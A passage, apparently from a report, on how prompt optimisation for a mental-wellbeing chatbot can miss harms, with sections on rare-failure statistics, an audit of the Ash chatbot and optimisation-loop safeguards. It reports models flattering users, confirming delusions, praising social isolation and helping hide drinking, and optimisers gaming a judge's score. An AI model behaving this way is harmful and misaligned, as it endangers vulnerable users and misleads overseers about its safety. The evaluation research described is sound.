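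Taking the highest rate in each run exaggerates any increase. But if the true rate had stayed at 8%, the highest rate in 50 independent tests of 300 requests each would be about 12%, so chance is a poor explanation for 24% or 27%. Taking the highest rate also makes the result for general helpfulness more convincing, since even that rate was below the starting rate.

The experiment used one model and one collection of requests, and the paper gives a single result for each metric. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of metric can determine whether optimisation makes a chatbot more or less harmful, but not which metrics are safe for other systems. Few users of a wellbeing service send requests like those in HarmBench, but its developers could make a similar mistake if they chose "correctness" because it sounds more objective than "helpfulness".

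### Supportive prompts

A more relevant choice for the wellbeing chatbot is how supportive to make it. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) compared three system prompts on six models. One prompt was empty, and another told the model to be a supportive, empathetic and friendly companion. The most extreme called for intense warmth, emphatic validation of whatever the user felt, and replies that would leave the user with a sense of complete acceptance.

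Each model answered 80 invented messages under each prompt, which gave 1,440 replies. The messages covered work and study stress, body image and eating disorders, loneliness, and substance use. In each, the user described an unhealthy behaviour and asked for support that a safe assistant should not simply give. GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 2 on six qualities, and its grades agreed reasonably well with the researchers' ratings of 144 replies.

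| Quality (average score, 0 to 2) | Empty prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic understanding | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Avoids endorsing harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Keeps appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

The supportive prompt made replies more empathic without a significant loss of safety. The strongly validating prompt lowered all four safety scores, but its empathy score was almost the same as the supportive prompt's, so an optimiser that scored only empathy would choose between the two almost at random. The strongly validating prompt also lowered the score for constructive support, so a broader measure of care would have detected part of the problem even without safety items.

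The replies show what the lower scores mean. One user wanted encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone. Under the strongly validating prompt, several models praised this as independence or strength, and one suggested aiming for 30 or 40 days. Another user, who drank alone in a garage, asked how to hide the bottles from the family, and several models gave step-by-step instructions. In some replies, the model gave a brief warning but still helped with the unsafe plan.

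Safety fell sharply for the Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed consistently safe. Developers who optimise a warm prompt on one model therefore need to retest its safety if they move it to a cheaper model.

Lalwani and Salam wrote the prompts by hand, so their results show what an optimiser would cause if it moved towards strong validation, but not how likely that is. They also tested only single messages, all of which invited a bad answer, so the scores are weak evidence about everyday conversations.

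### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a real product, although the cause was in the model's weights, not its system prompt. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

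OpenAI had trained the update with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI posted a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

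Pre-release checks did not stop the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live traffic) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, so none of its metrics measured what concerned them. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

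The mistaken reward was used to train weights, and prompt optimisation might respond less strongly to the same ratings. The failure of the evaluations is relevant to both methods, because a developer who used similar tests to choose between prompts would have the same gap. The emergency change to the system prompt also suggests that prompts have some influence over sycophancy, though OpenAI published no figures on how much the change helped.

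### What users' ratings leave out

Research on Anthropic's Claude suggests that the problem with users' ratings is not limited to OpenAI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to make judgements or take actions that did not reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed.

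In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average where the risk was moderate or severe. This was true even when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted against their values or made a judgement that did not reflect them, probably because many of those transcripts included expressions of regret. A rating can reflect harm that the user has noticed, but a user who believes something false has no reason to complain about it.

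These ratings come from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (a kind of reward model) that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. In artificial conversations designed to bring out the problem, it sometimes preferred the reply more likely to distort the user's judgement, so including harmlessness in the objective did not reliably cover this harm.

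### Harms that no single reply contains

Some harms arise from a sequence of replies that would each look acceptable alone. A user with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether touching a door handle could have made her ill. The chatbot reassures her and she feels better, but the worry returns and she asks again. The relief teaches her to keep asking, which helps maintain the disorder. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one example of a chatbot's supportive behaviour worsening a user's particular vulnerability.

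Researchers tested nine chatbots with 30 kinds of simulated user, each with a condition such as mania or depression and an aim such as seeking reassurance. A judge scored every turn of the 810 conversations, each at most 10 turns long. On average, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some became worse gradually or soon after the start, and in others the chatbot recovered. The model playing the user was set up to expose failures, so real users might bring them out more slowly or not at all.

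Combining the scores of individual turns into one number can hide how risk changes during a conversation. Suppose a judge rates risk from 1 to 10, and two conversations score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1. Both average 2.5, although the chatbot becomes more dangerous in the first and safer in the second. Scoring only the last reply would separate them, but it would also give the lowest possible risk score to a conversation that scored 1, 4, 4, 1.

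Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that safety tests should score the whole course of a dialogue. They want evaluators to report when risk first appears, how it develops, and whether the chatbot tries to intervene early and keeps trying. They also recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations, since many tests use about five turns while harmful exchanges can run to hundreds of turns over days or weeks. They still consider checks on individual replies essential for acute dangers, such as a request for a way to die. Their article is an argument by clinicians and researchers, and it includes no trial showing that scoring whole dialogues predicts harm better.

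VERA-MH grades whole conversations by their worst faults, but each conversation begins with a new simulated user. The test therefore cannot show whether someone's use of the chatbot grows from 20 minutes in March to four hours a night by May.

### Users with delusions

A chatbot can pass a test on distress and still fail some distressed users, such as those with delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One such message might be ordinary flattery, but hundreds can help sustain a false belief.

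*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when simulated users are both distressed and delusional. The researchers based 30 personas on features of 40 documented cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. Each persona had matched 16-turn conversations with six models. In one version, the user became increasingly distressed and mentioned harming themselves or someone else in the last four turns. In the other, the user also held a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was conscious or that they had received a spiritual revelation.

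GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed users' delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. One of the three, OLMo-3-7B, directed users to some form of help in 37.2% of its replies in the last four turns when there was no delusion, but in only 8.3% when there was. When asked to assess users' distress before replying, the models recognised it almost as often in delusional users as in others, so a failure to notice distress does not explain the difference.

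Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the failure builds up as a model accepts one delusional premise after another. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44), though this does not establish the cause. How quickly distress increased made no detectable difference to the average outcome.

One attempted fix is especially relevant to prompt optimisation. The researchers had the open models assess the user's distress before replying. In conversations without delusions, this multiplied the odds of a worse rating for enabling harm by 0.36. In conversations with delusions, that figure is multiplied by a further 2.69, giving 0.97, which is almost no effect. If all the simulated users in the wellbeing test were distressed but not delusional, the score would correctly show that the change helped them, but the developers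 could not tell from it that the change did almost nothing for users with delusions.

Asking the models to look for delusions and giving them guidance on how to respond reduced how often they confirmed false beliefs. But this depended on the models recognising a delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. Developers most want to improve small models like this one by optimising prompts, because they are cheap to run.

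### Harms outside the transcript

In the longest experiment of this kind, the harm did not appear in the conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The rest used no chatbot. A single system prompt made the sycophantic version agree with people and affirm their views.

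After each session, people who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and were in a better mood than those who used the neutral one. Yet over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also became nearly as willing to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. A developer who optimised for the end-of-session ratings would have chosen the sycophantic prompt.

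The differences were small, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects where uncritical support could do harm. The experiment is evidence of lower satisfaction and a shift in where people look for advice, but the researchers found no reduction in the time people spent with others. Whether social withdrawal would follow after months of use is unknown. Letting users choose a style may not help. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions preferred the sycophantic one.

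A judge given only the text cannot measure how satisfied people are with their friends. Similarly, Morrin and colleagues argue that two people can write similar messages when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. They recommend asking users how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and following up on their sleep and behaviour.

### Adding the missing metric

Developers who discover that a harm is missing from the cost function can often add it. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release evaluations. The wellbeing team could add delusional personas to its test, along with a question about whether the chatbot confirmed a false belief. This works when the harm is visible in the transcript, the simulated users can provoke it and the judge can recognise it. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, the judge agreed well with human annotators on whether a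 reply confirmed a delusion, which is some evidence that a judge can recognise this harm. Its agreement on measures of empathy was much weaker.

Such an addition would be affordable. At about $220 per VERA-MH test, testing 50 candidate prompts would cost $11,000, and adding personas would raise the cost roughly in proportion. Measuring effects on people's lives is far more expensive. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group, so comparing 50 prompts on the same scale would need 17,000 people for three weeks. The developers could instead count validating phrases in the transcripts, but an optimiser could lower the count by making the chatbot flatter people in different words.

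New metrics can also conflict with existing ones. A heavy penalty for validation might make the chatbot cold, much as a heavy penalty for missed crises can make it refuse too often. In the delusion study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was safe but more dismissive of users' emotions than GPT-5.5, which was equally safe. GPT-5.5's result suggests that good design can avoid at least some of these conflicts.

Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of harm can make others worse. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared existing chatbots and did not test the effect of changing one. One pattern, in which most of the 13 risks rose and fell together, accounted for 62.4% of the variation between conversations. A second pattern, which separated harms such as dependence and avoidance from more overt ones such as stigma and harm to others, accounted for only 8.5%.

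Developers who cannot measure every harm may still reduce some they have not listed by reducing one that they measure. The general helpfulness score in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* seems to have provided this kind of protection. But this relies on harms being correlated across ordinary chatbots, and by Goodhart's law that correlation may not hold once a chatbot is optimised against the cost function.

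A cost function can omit a harm that its developers know about. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, but its release tests did not measure sycophancy. Other harms are missing because nobody has thought of them. Good scores on every listed harm are no evidence that the list is complete, since the unscored harm $H_o$ could have any value while the cost $C$ is zero.

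The list can also become incomplete as people find new uses for a chatbot. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier. If users of the wellbeing chatbot started asking it to write messages to their partners, a rubric on suicide risk would not cover whether the messages expressed what the users meant. Sharma and colleagues found that some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

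## Rare harms and the limits of a finite test set

A harm can be in the rubric, and the judge can recognise it every time, and the optimiser may still take no account of it because it never happens during the test. Suppose the developers test each system prompt for the wellbeing chatbot on 500 simulated conversations. Suppose also that in one conversation in 10,000, the chatbot agrees with a user in crisis that their family would cope without them. The probability that none of the 500 conversations contains this failure is

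$$(1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 0.95.$$

In a million real conversations, it would happen about 100 times.

The optimiser can also make the failure more common without affecting the score. If a new prompt raised the rate tenfold, to one in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the 500 conversations contained it. The runs made during the search may also miss it. The largest GEPA search in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison used about 7,100 runs. Even if every run had been a new conversation, a one-in-10,000 failure would have had only about an even chance of appearing.

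If a rare failure turned up once in 500 cases, it would lower the average score by at most 0.002. For a chatbot that passes 90% of its cases, chance typically moves that average by about 0.013, so fixing the failure would barely improve a prompt's score. The judge's written note could still lead the reflection model to add a rule, but only if the failure appeared in one of the small batches it reads.

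### What a clean test rules out

Developers who see no failures in $n$ independent cases can work out how high the true failure rate might still be. They look for the rate $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Medical researchers use the same formula to plan small trials, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

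$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of n cases finds no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The approximation works well for more than about 30 cases. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the failure rate is probably near the limit, or that the rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

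The costs below assume about $1.10 per conversation, which is what VERA-MH's $220 for 200 conversations comes to.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 | $220 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | $550 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $3,300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $33,000 |

Testing 50 candidate prompts at the last of these sizes would cost $1.65 million.

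The rule assumes that the test detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a judge catches only a share $s$ of the failures, the limit rises to $3/(sn)$. The VERA-MH judges gave the worst grade to about 80% of the conversations that clinicians graded worst, so 500 clean cases from such a judge would set a limit of 0.75% instead of 0.6%. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, clean cases cannot limit the estimate of how often it occurs, however many there are.

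The cases also have to be independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers many children who each received several applications of varnish, none of whom had a reaction. A child who tolerates one application will probably tolerate the next, so the second adds less information. Because there were no reactions, the paper couldn't estimate how correlated each child's outcomes were, so it calculated the limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

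The same issue arises in VERA-MH, which runs two conversations with each of its 100 personas. If the two conversations are independent, 200 clean ones put an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of harm. If their correlation is 0.5, they count as about 133 independent cases and the limit rises to 2.25%. If they are completely correlated, they count as 100 and the limit is 3%. Running each persona 20 times would produce 2,000 conversations, but with complete correlation within each persona they would still count as only 100 independent cases.

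### Choosing among clean runs

Selection makes a clean result weaker evidence. A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a chance of $0.995^{200}$, or 37%, of passing 200 cases without a failure. If the optimiser produces ten such prompts and the developers test each on its own 200 cases, the chance that at least one has a clean run is

$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^{10} \approx 0.99.$$

The developers will almost certainly have a prompt with a perfect safety score to release, although all ten fail in one conversation in 200.

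In this example the rule of three would still give a correct limit, since 0.5% is below 1.5%. But the developers can no longer count on that. If all ten prompts failed 1.5% of the time, each would have a 5% chance of a clean run, and the chance of at least one clean run would be 39%. With $k$ candidates, this chance is at most $k$ times the chance for a single prompt. Setting $k(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives a corrected limit of

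$$p \approx \frac{3 + \ln k}{n}.$$

When ten candidates are tested on 200 cases and the selected one causes no harm in any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about 2.6%, after correcting for the number of candidates. The correction grows slowly as candidates are added. With 50 candidates, it takes about 69,000 cases without harm to exclude a rate of one in 10,000, compared with 30,000 for a single candidate.

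However, the corrected limit assumes that nobody wrote the prompts using the test cases, whereas a prompt optimiser learns from those cases. If the developers test the chosen prompt on new cases that the optimiser has not used, the plain $3/n$ applies again.

Clean runs also produce ties. A prompt that fails 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance of a clean run on 200 cases, so it will often tie with one that fails five times as often. Developers who break the tie by choosing the more useful prompt could easily pick the more dangerous one.

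### How often crises come up

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the main public figures on how often people in crisis write to a general chatbot.

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The suicide-risk figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A random sample of 500 messages would contain no sign of suicide risk 78% of the time, and no sign of psychosis or mania 95% of the time. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they could change materially, because small differences in how it measures such rare events have a large effect.

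OpenAI's next public update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week but gave no new rates. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the 0.15% figure, which comes to about 1.35 million people a week for an audience of that size. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, that would be about 13,500 people.

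A service that people join for emotional support should have a higher share of conversations that involve a crisis. The wellbeing example assumes 1%, and an audit of a real mental-health chatbot found a similar rate.

### The audit of Ash

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Ash's model can respond to risk by offering crisis resources, such as the US 988 lifeline. A separate classifier reads users' messages and displays a banner with resources when it detects suicide or self-harm risk. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for real conversations in which a user showed such a risk but the model offered no resources and no banner appeared.

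The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge read each conversation four times and labelled it for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a missed conversation to the psychologists. This gave them more false alarms than they could keep up with, so for December the researchers required three flags in four.

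| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Flagged, but the classifier had caught them | 300 | 156 |
| Conversations the psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Conversations with confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning resources, although the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later.

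Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 1.5 in 10,000. At that rate, a test of 500 conversations from the same source would contain no failures 93% of the time. All three failures came from September, but this is weak evidence that Ash had improved by December, because even at a constant rate, three failures would all fall in the same month a quarter of the time.

Stamatis and colleagues also report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 out of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. Many of those 800 users were not at risk. In their methods, however, they define the rate as a share of conversations with confirmed risk, which would make it 3 out of 80, or 3.8%. That figure is probably too high for at-risk users as a whole, because it leaves out the 456 users the classifier caught. If all of them were really at risk, the rate would be about 0.6%.

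The audit could find only conversations the judge had flagged. To check for cases the judge had missed, psychologists read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found a risk of suicide or self-harm in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.5% on the failure rate across all conversations.

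This limit is much less reassuring than it looks, because only 1% of the 600 conversations involved any risk. A limit of 0.5% of all conversations would allow Ash to fail half of the people at risk. Using the six relevant conversations alone and the exact formula, the upper limit on Ash's failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 39\%.$$

The estimate of the judge's sensitivity, the share of at-risk conversations that it flags, comes only from the same six conversations. The judge flagged all six, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. A judge that flags 54% of such conversations would still flag six in a row 2.5% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues divide the three known failures by 54% and estimate at most about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. They assume that Ash fails no more often in the conversations the judge misses than in those it flags, but a hint that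 is too indirect for the judge could easily be too indirect for Ash as well.

Four of the audit's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and users who share their data may differ from those who don't. The audit also covers only suicide and self-harm. Still, it is much better evidence about rare failures than a simulated test of the usual size, and the researchers acknowledge that some failures could be too rare to detect in 600 conversations.

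### A judge's errors when risk is rare

In the random sample, the judge flagged 11 conversations and the psychologists confirmed six of them. Its predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, was therefore 55%. Yet the judge had wrongly flagged only 5 of the 594 conversations without risk, or 0.84%. Predictive value depends on the base rate as well as the judge. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations with risk, $s$ the sensitivity and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then

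$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + a(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies this to the same judge at different base rates, on the generous assumption that it catches every real case.

| Share with risk | Real cases per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 421 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 833 | 55% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 841 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 842 | 1% |

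This judge would look nearly perfect on a test set where half the cases were crises, but at the rate of suicidal messages on ChatGPT, about 17 of every 18 flags would be wrong. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

False alarms are a problem for an optimiser because they count towards the score. Suppose the chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000, and the judge wrongly reports a failure in 0.84% of sound conversations. The measured failure rate is then about 0.85%. Eliminating every real failure would lower it only to 0.84%, but a prompt could lower it much further just by avoiding phrases that trigger false alarms.

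### Adding crises to the test

Developers need far fewer test cases if they simulate only the conversations in which the failure can happen. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis and the chatbot fails in 1% of those, the overall rate is one in 10,000. To exclude a higher rate, developers need 30,000 conversations without a failure if they choose them at random, but only 300 if all of them involve a crisis, which reduces the cost from $33,000 to $330.

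The saving is real only if the simulated crises resemble real ones. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it, but the model recognised it and offered crisis resources. Clinicians writing personas would be unlikely to think of such a code.

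If developers reweight an enriched test to match real frequencies, the rare harm loses most of its influence again. For example, in a test with 250 crises and 250 ordinary conversations, a chatbot might miss 10% of the crises and needlessly redirect users in 20% of the ordinary conversations. If crises make up 1% of real use and both errors are weighted equally, eliminating every missed crisis improves the reweighted cost by only 0.001. Chance variation in the 250 ordinary conversations typically moves that cost by 0.025. Developers therefore have to give missed crises a high severity weight or look at the crisis results separately.

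OpenAI relies heavily on difficult test cases. In 2025, its automated evaluation scored a new version of GPT-5 at 91% on more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent average traffic. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its newer tests for delusions and emotional reliance around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. Choosing cases this way may overstate the next model's improvement, because some of the old model's failures were probably due to chance, and it would also do better on a second attempt.

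Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These rates are per response, so the share of conversations containing a violation can be much higher than 1%. If a conversation has 20 responses and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, about 18% of conversations will contain at least one violation.

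### Searching for failures

A test also stops being useful to an optimiser once every prompt passes it. Stamatis and colleagues ran four published benchmarks on Ash and six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every model scored close to 100% on two of them, SimpleSafetyTests and a set of attempts to extract suicide and self-harm methods over several turns. On another, a set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, the general-purpose models gave harmful responses between 17% and 52% of the time, compared with 6% for Ash. The near-perfect scores were therefore a poor guide to how the models would respond to differently worded requests.

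Developers can search for new failures by having a second language model write messages as a user, keep those that bring the chatbot closest to a harmful reply, and vary them until it gives one. They can then add the messages that caused harmful replies to the test set, so that the optimiser can correct those failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the weaknesses of searching for inputs that make a model fail. A search can produce failures that no real user would ever trigger. It can also miss common ones because it varies the wrong part of the input or stops before it finds the worst case. Since the search selects for bad cases, the number it finds doesn't measure how often users will meet them. If developers add twenty rules to a wellbeing prompt to handle contrived messages, the agent could become worse for users who never send such messages.

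### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues propose estimating the risk of failures too rare to appear in the test. A message that receives a safe reply once may receive a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. The researchers call the probability that a message receives a harmful reply its elicitation probability. They measure it for every message in the test and extrapolate from the highest values, because a few messages often account for most of the risk.

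Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one message in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and fit a straight line relating $-\log(-\log Q(n))$ to $\log n$. On this line, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, one message in 100 produces a harmful reply at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 1% of the time. If $Q$ is this probability, $-\log_{10} Q$ falls from 3 to 2 with a tenfold increase in messages, so it is multiplied by 2/3. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase, $-\log_{10} Q$ falls to 4/3 at 10,000 messages, a probability of 4.6%, and to 8/9 at 100,000, a probability of 13%. The developers would forecast that the worst of 100,000 real messages will produce a harmful reply about 13% of the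 time, compared with 1% for the worst message in the test.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts from 900 messages to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values.

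In a second experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely a model would be to make choices such as seeking power under the worst of them. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The model only answered multiple-choice questions, and the result may not carry over to optimised prompts, because an optimiser does not draw prompts at random as the researchers did.

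Cost would be a serious obstacle for the wellbeing chatbot. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model, which takes a single pass. A harmful conversation can take many forms, so the developers would have to estimate its probability by running each test conversation many times. Running 1,000 conversations 100 times each would cost about $110,000 per prompt at VERA-MH's price. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on messages that clearly won't be among the worst, which would save some of the cost. The method also assumes that test messages come from the same source as real ones, so a forecast based on simulated users would apply only to simulated users.

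The forecast can help optimisation by distinguishing between two prompts that produced no failures in testing. If the worst test conversation goes wrong 1% of the time under one prompt and 0.01% under another, the second is probably safer. Jones and colleagues did not use their forecasts to choose prompts. If developers did, the forecast would become the target, and an optimiser might lower it by improving only the ten worst test conversations.

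### Scoring the worst conversations

A cheaper change is to score each prompt by its worst conversations instead of the mean. The developers sort the costs of $n$ conversations from highest to lowest, $c_{(1)} \ge c_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and average the first $m$:

$$C_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_{(i)}.$$

In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value at risk. Suppose two prompts, D and E, have the following costs in 100 test conversations.

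| Prompt | Cost in 95 conversations | Cost in the other 5 | Mean of all 100 | Mean of the worst 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.064 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.080 | 0.27 |

An optimiser that minimised the mean would choose D, which is slightly better for most users but very bad for five. One that minimised the average of the worst 5% would choose E. GEPA would return D because its final choice depends on the overall average.

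The worst-case average depends on far fewer conversations than the overall mean. In a test of 500, the worst 5% is 25 conversations, and if their costs vary as much as the rest, their average is about 4.5 times as noisy as the mean of all 500. This noise makes it more likely that a candidate will win by luck, so the developers need more test cases or fewer candidates.

The judge's mistakes also rank among the worst conversations. A judge that wrongly reports a severe failure in 0.84% of sound conversations will produce about four such reports in 500, and all four will be among the worst 25. If real failures occur once in 10,000 conversations, the severe failures reported in those 25 will usually all be false. A clinician could read the 25 transcripts and remove the mistakes, but would have to do this for every candidate. If the test contains no example of the failure, the worst 25 conversations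 will be the ones with the chatbot's clumsiest replies, and the optimiser will choose the prompt that makes those replies less clumsy.

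## Safeguards inside the optimisation loop

Developers can also change the loop around the score by limiting what the optimiser may edit, splitting the work so that no component approves its own changes, and keeping some tests out of the optimiser's reach. Wahi built PROCTOR, a system that combines these measures, in response to the failures he had recorded, and he published a count of the changes it stopped. Much of the evidence on how such safeguards work in practice comes from his account.

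### Splitting the work

An optimiser that can write, approve and install a prompt can deploy a bad change on its own. PROCTOR divides these powers among four components. A critic reads the failed cases and explains what went wrong, but may not suggest new wording. A drafter uses the explanation to propose an edit, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. Only a coordinator can open files, run the tests and install the new prompt. The critic, drafter and reviewer are language models without tools, so they cannot search for an answer key.

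In the wellbeing service, this would prevent a model that had just written "ask everyone to confirm they are safe" from also approving that instruction for release. The model could still write it, because it works from the cases that the judge marked as failures and will tend to propose whatever the judge rewards.

The drafter can also end up optimising for the reviewer's approval. When the reviewer rejects an edit, the drafter gets up to three attempts and can use the objections to its earlier drafts. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit this reviewer better. All the components come from one model family, so the reviewer may also share the judge's preferences. Wahi reports no comparison with an undivided loop, so the benefit of dividing it is unmeasured.

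### Limits on the edit

Before the reviewer sees an edit, the coordinator runs four checks in ordinary code. It rejects an edit that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions (five if the critic has asked for a larger restructuring). It searches the new text for instructions to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services. Finally, it applies the edit to a copy of the prompt and confirms that the software can still read it and that the required output format is unchanged. The last check would have caught the rewrite that crashed a scoring script by turning the agent's findings into a list.

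Size limits help keep a prompt short enough for a person to read. *PrefPO* reports that existing optimisers produced prompts that were 14.7 times as long as the originals or had 34% repetitive content. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes similar limits at Dropbox. Engineers optimising the company's chat assistant restricted most edits to small, targeted changes and added automated checks on the prompt's structure, completeness and size.

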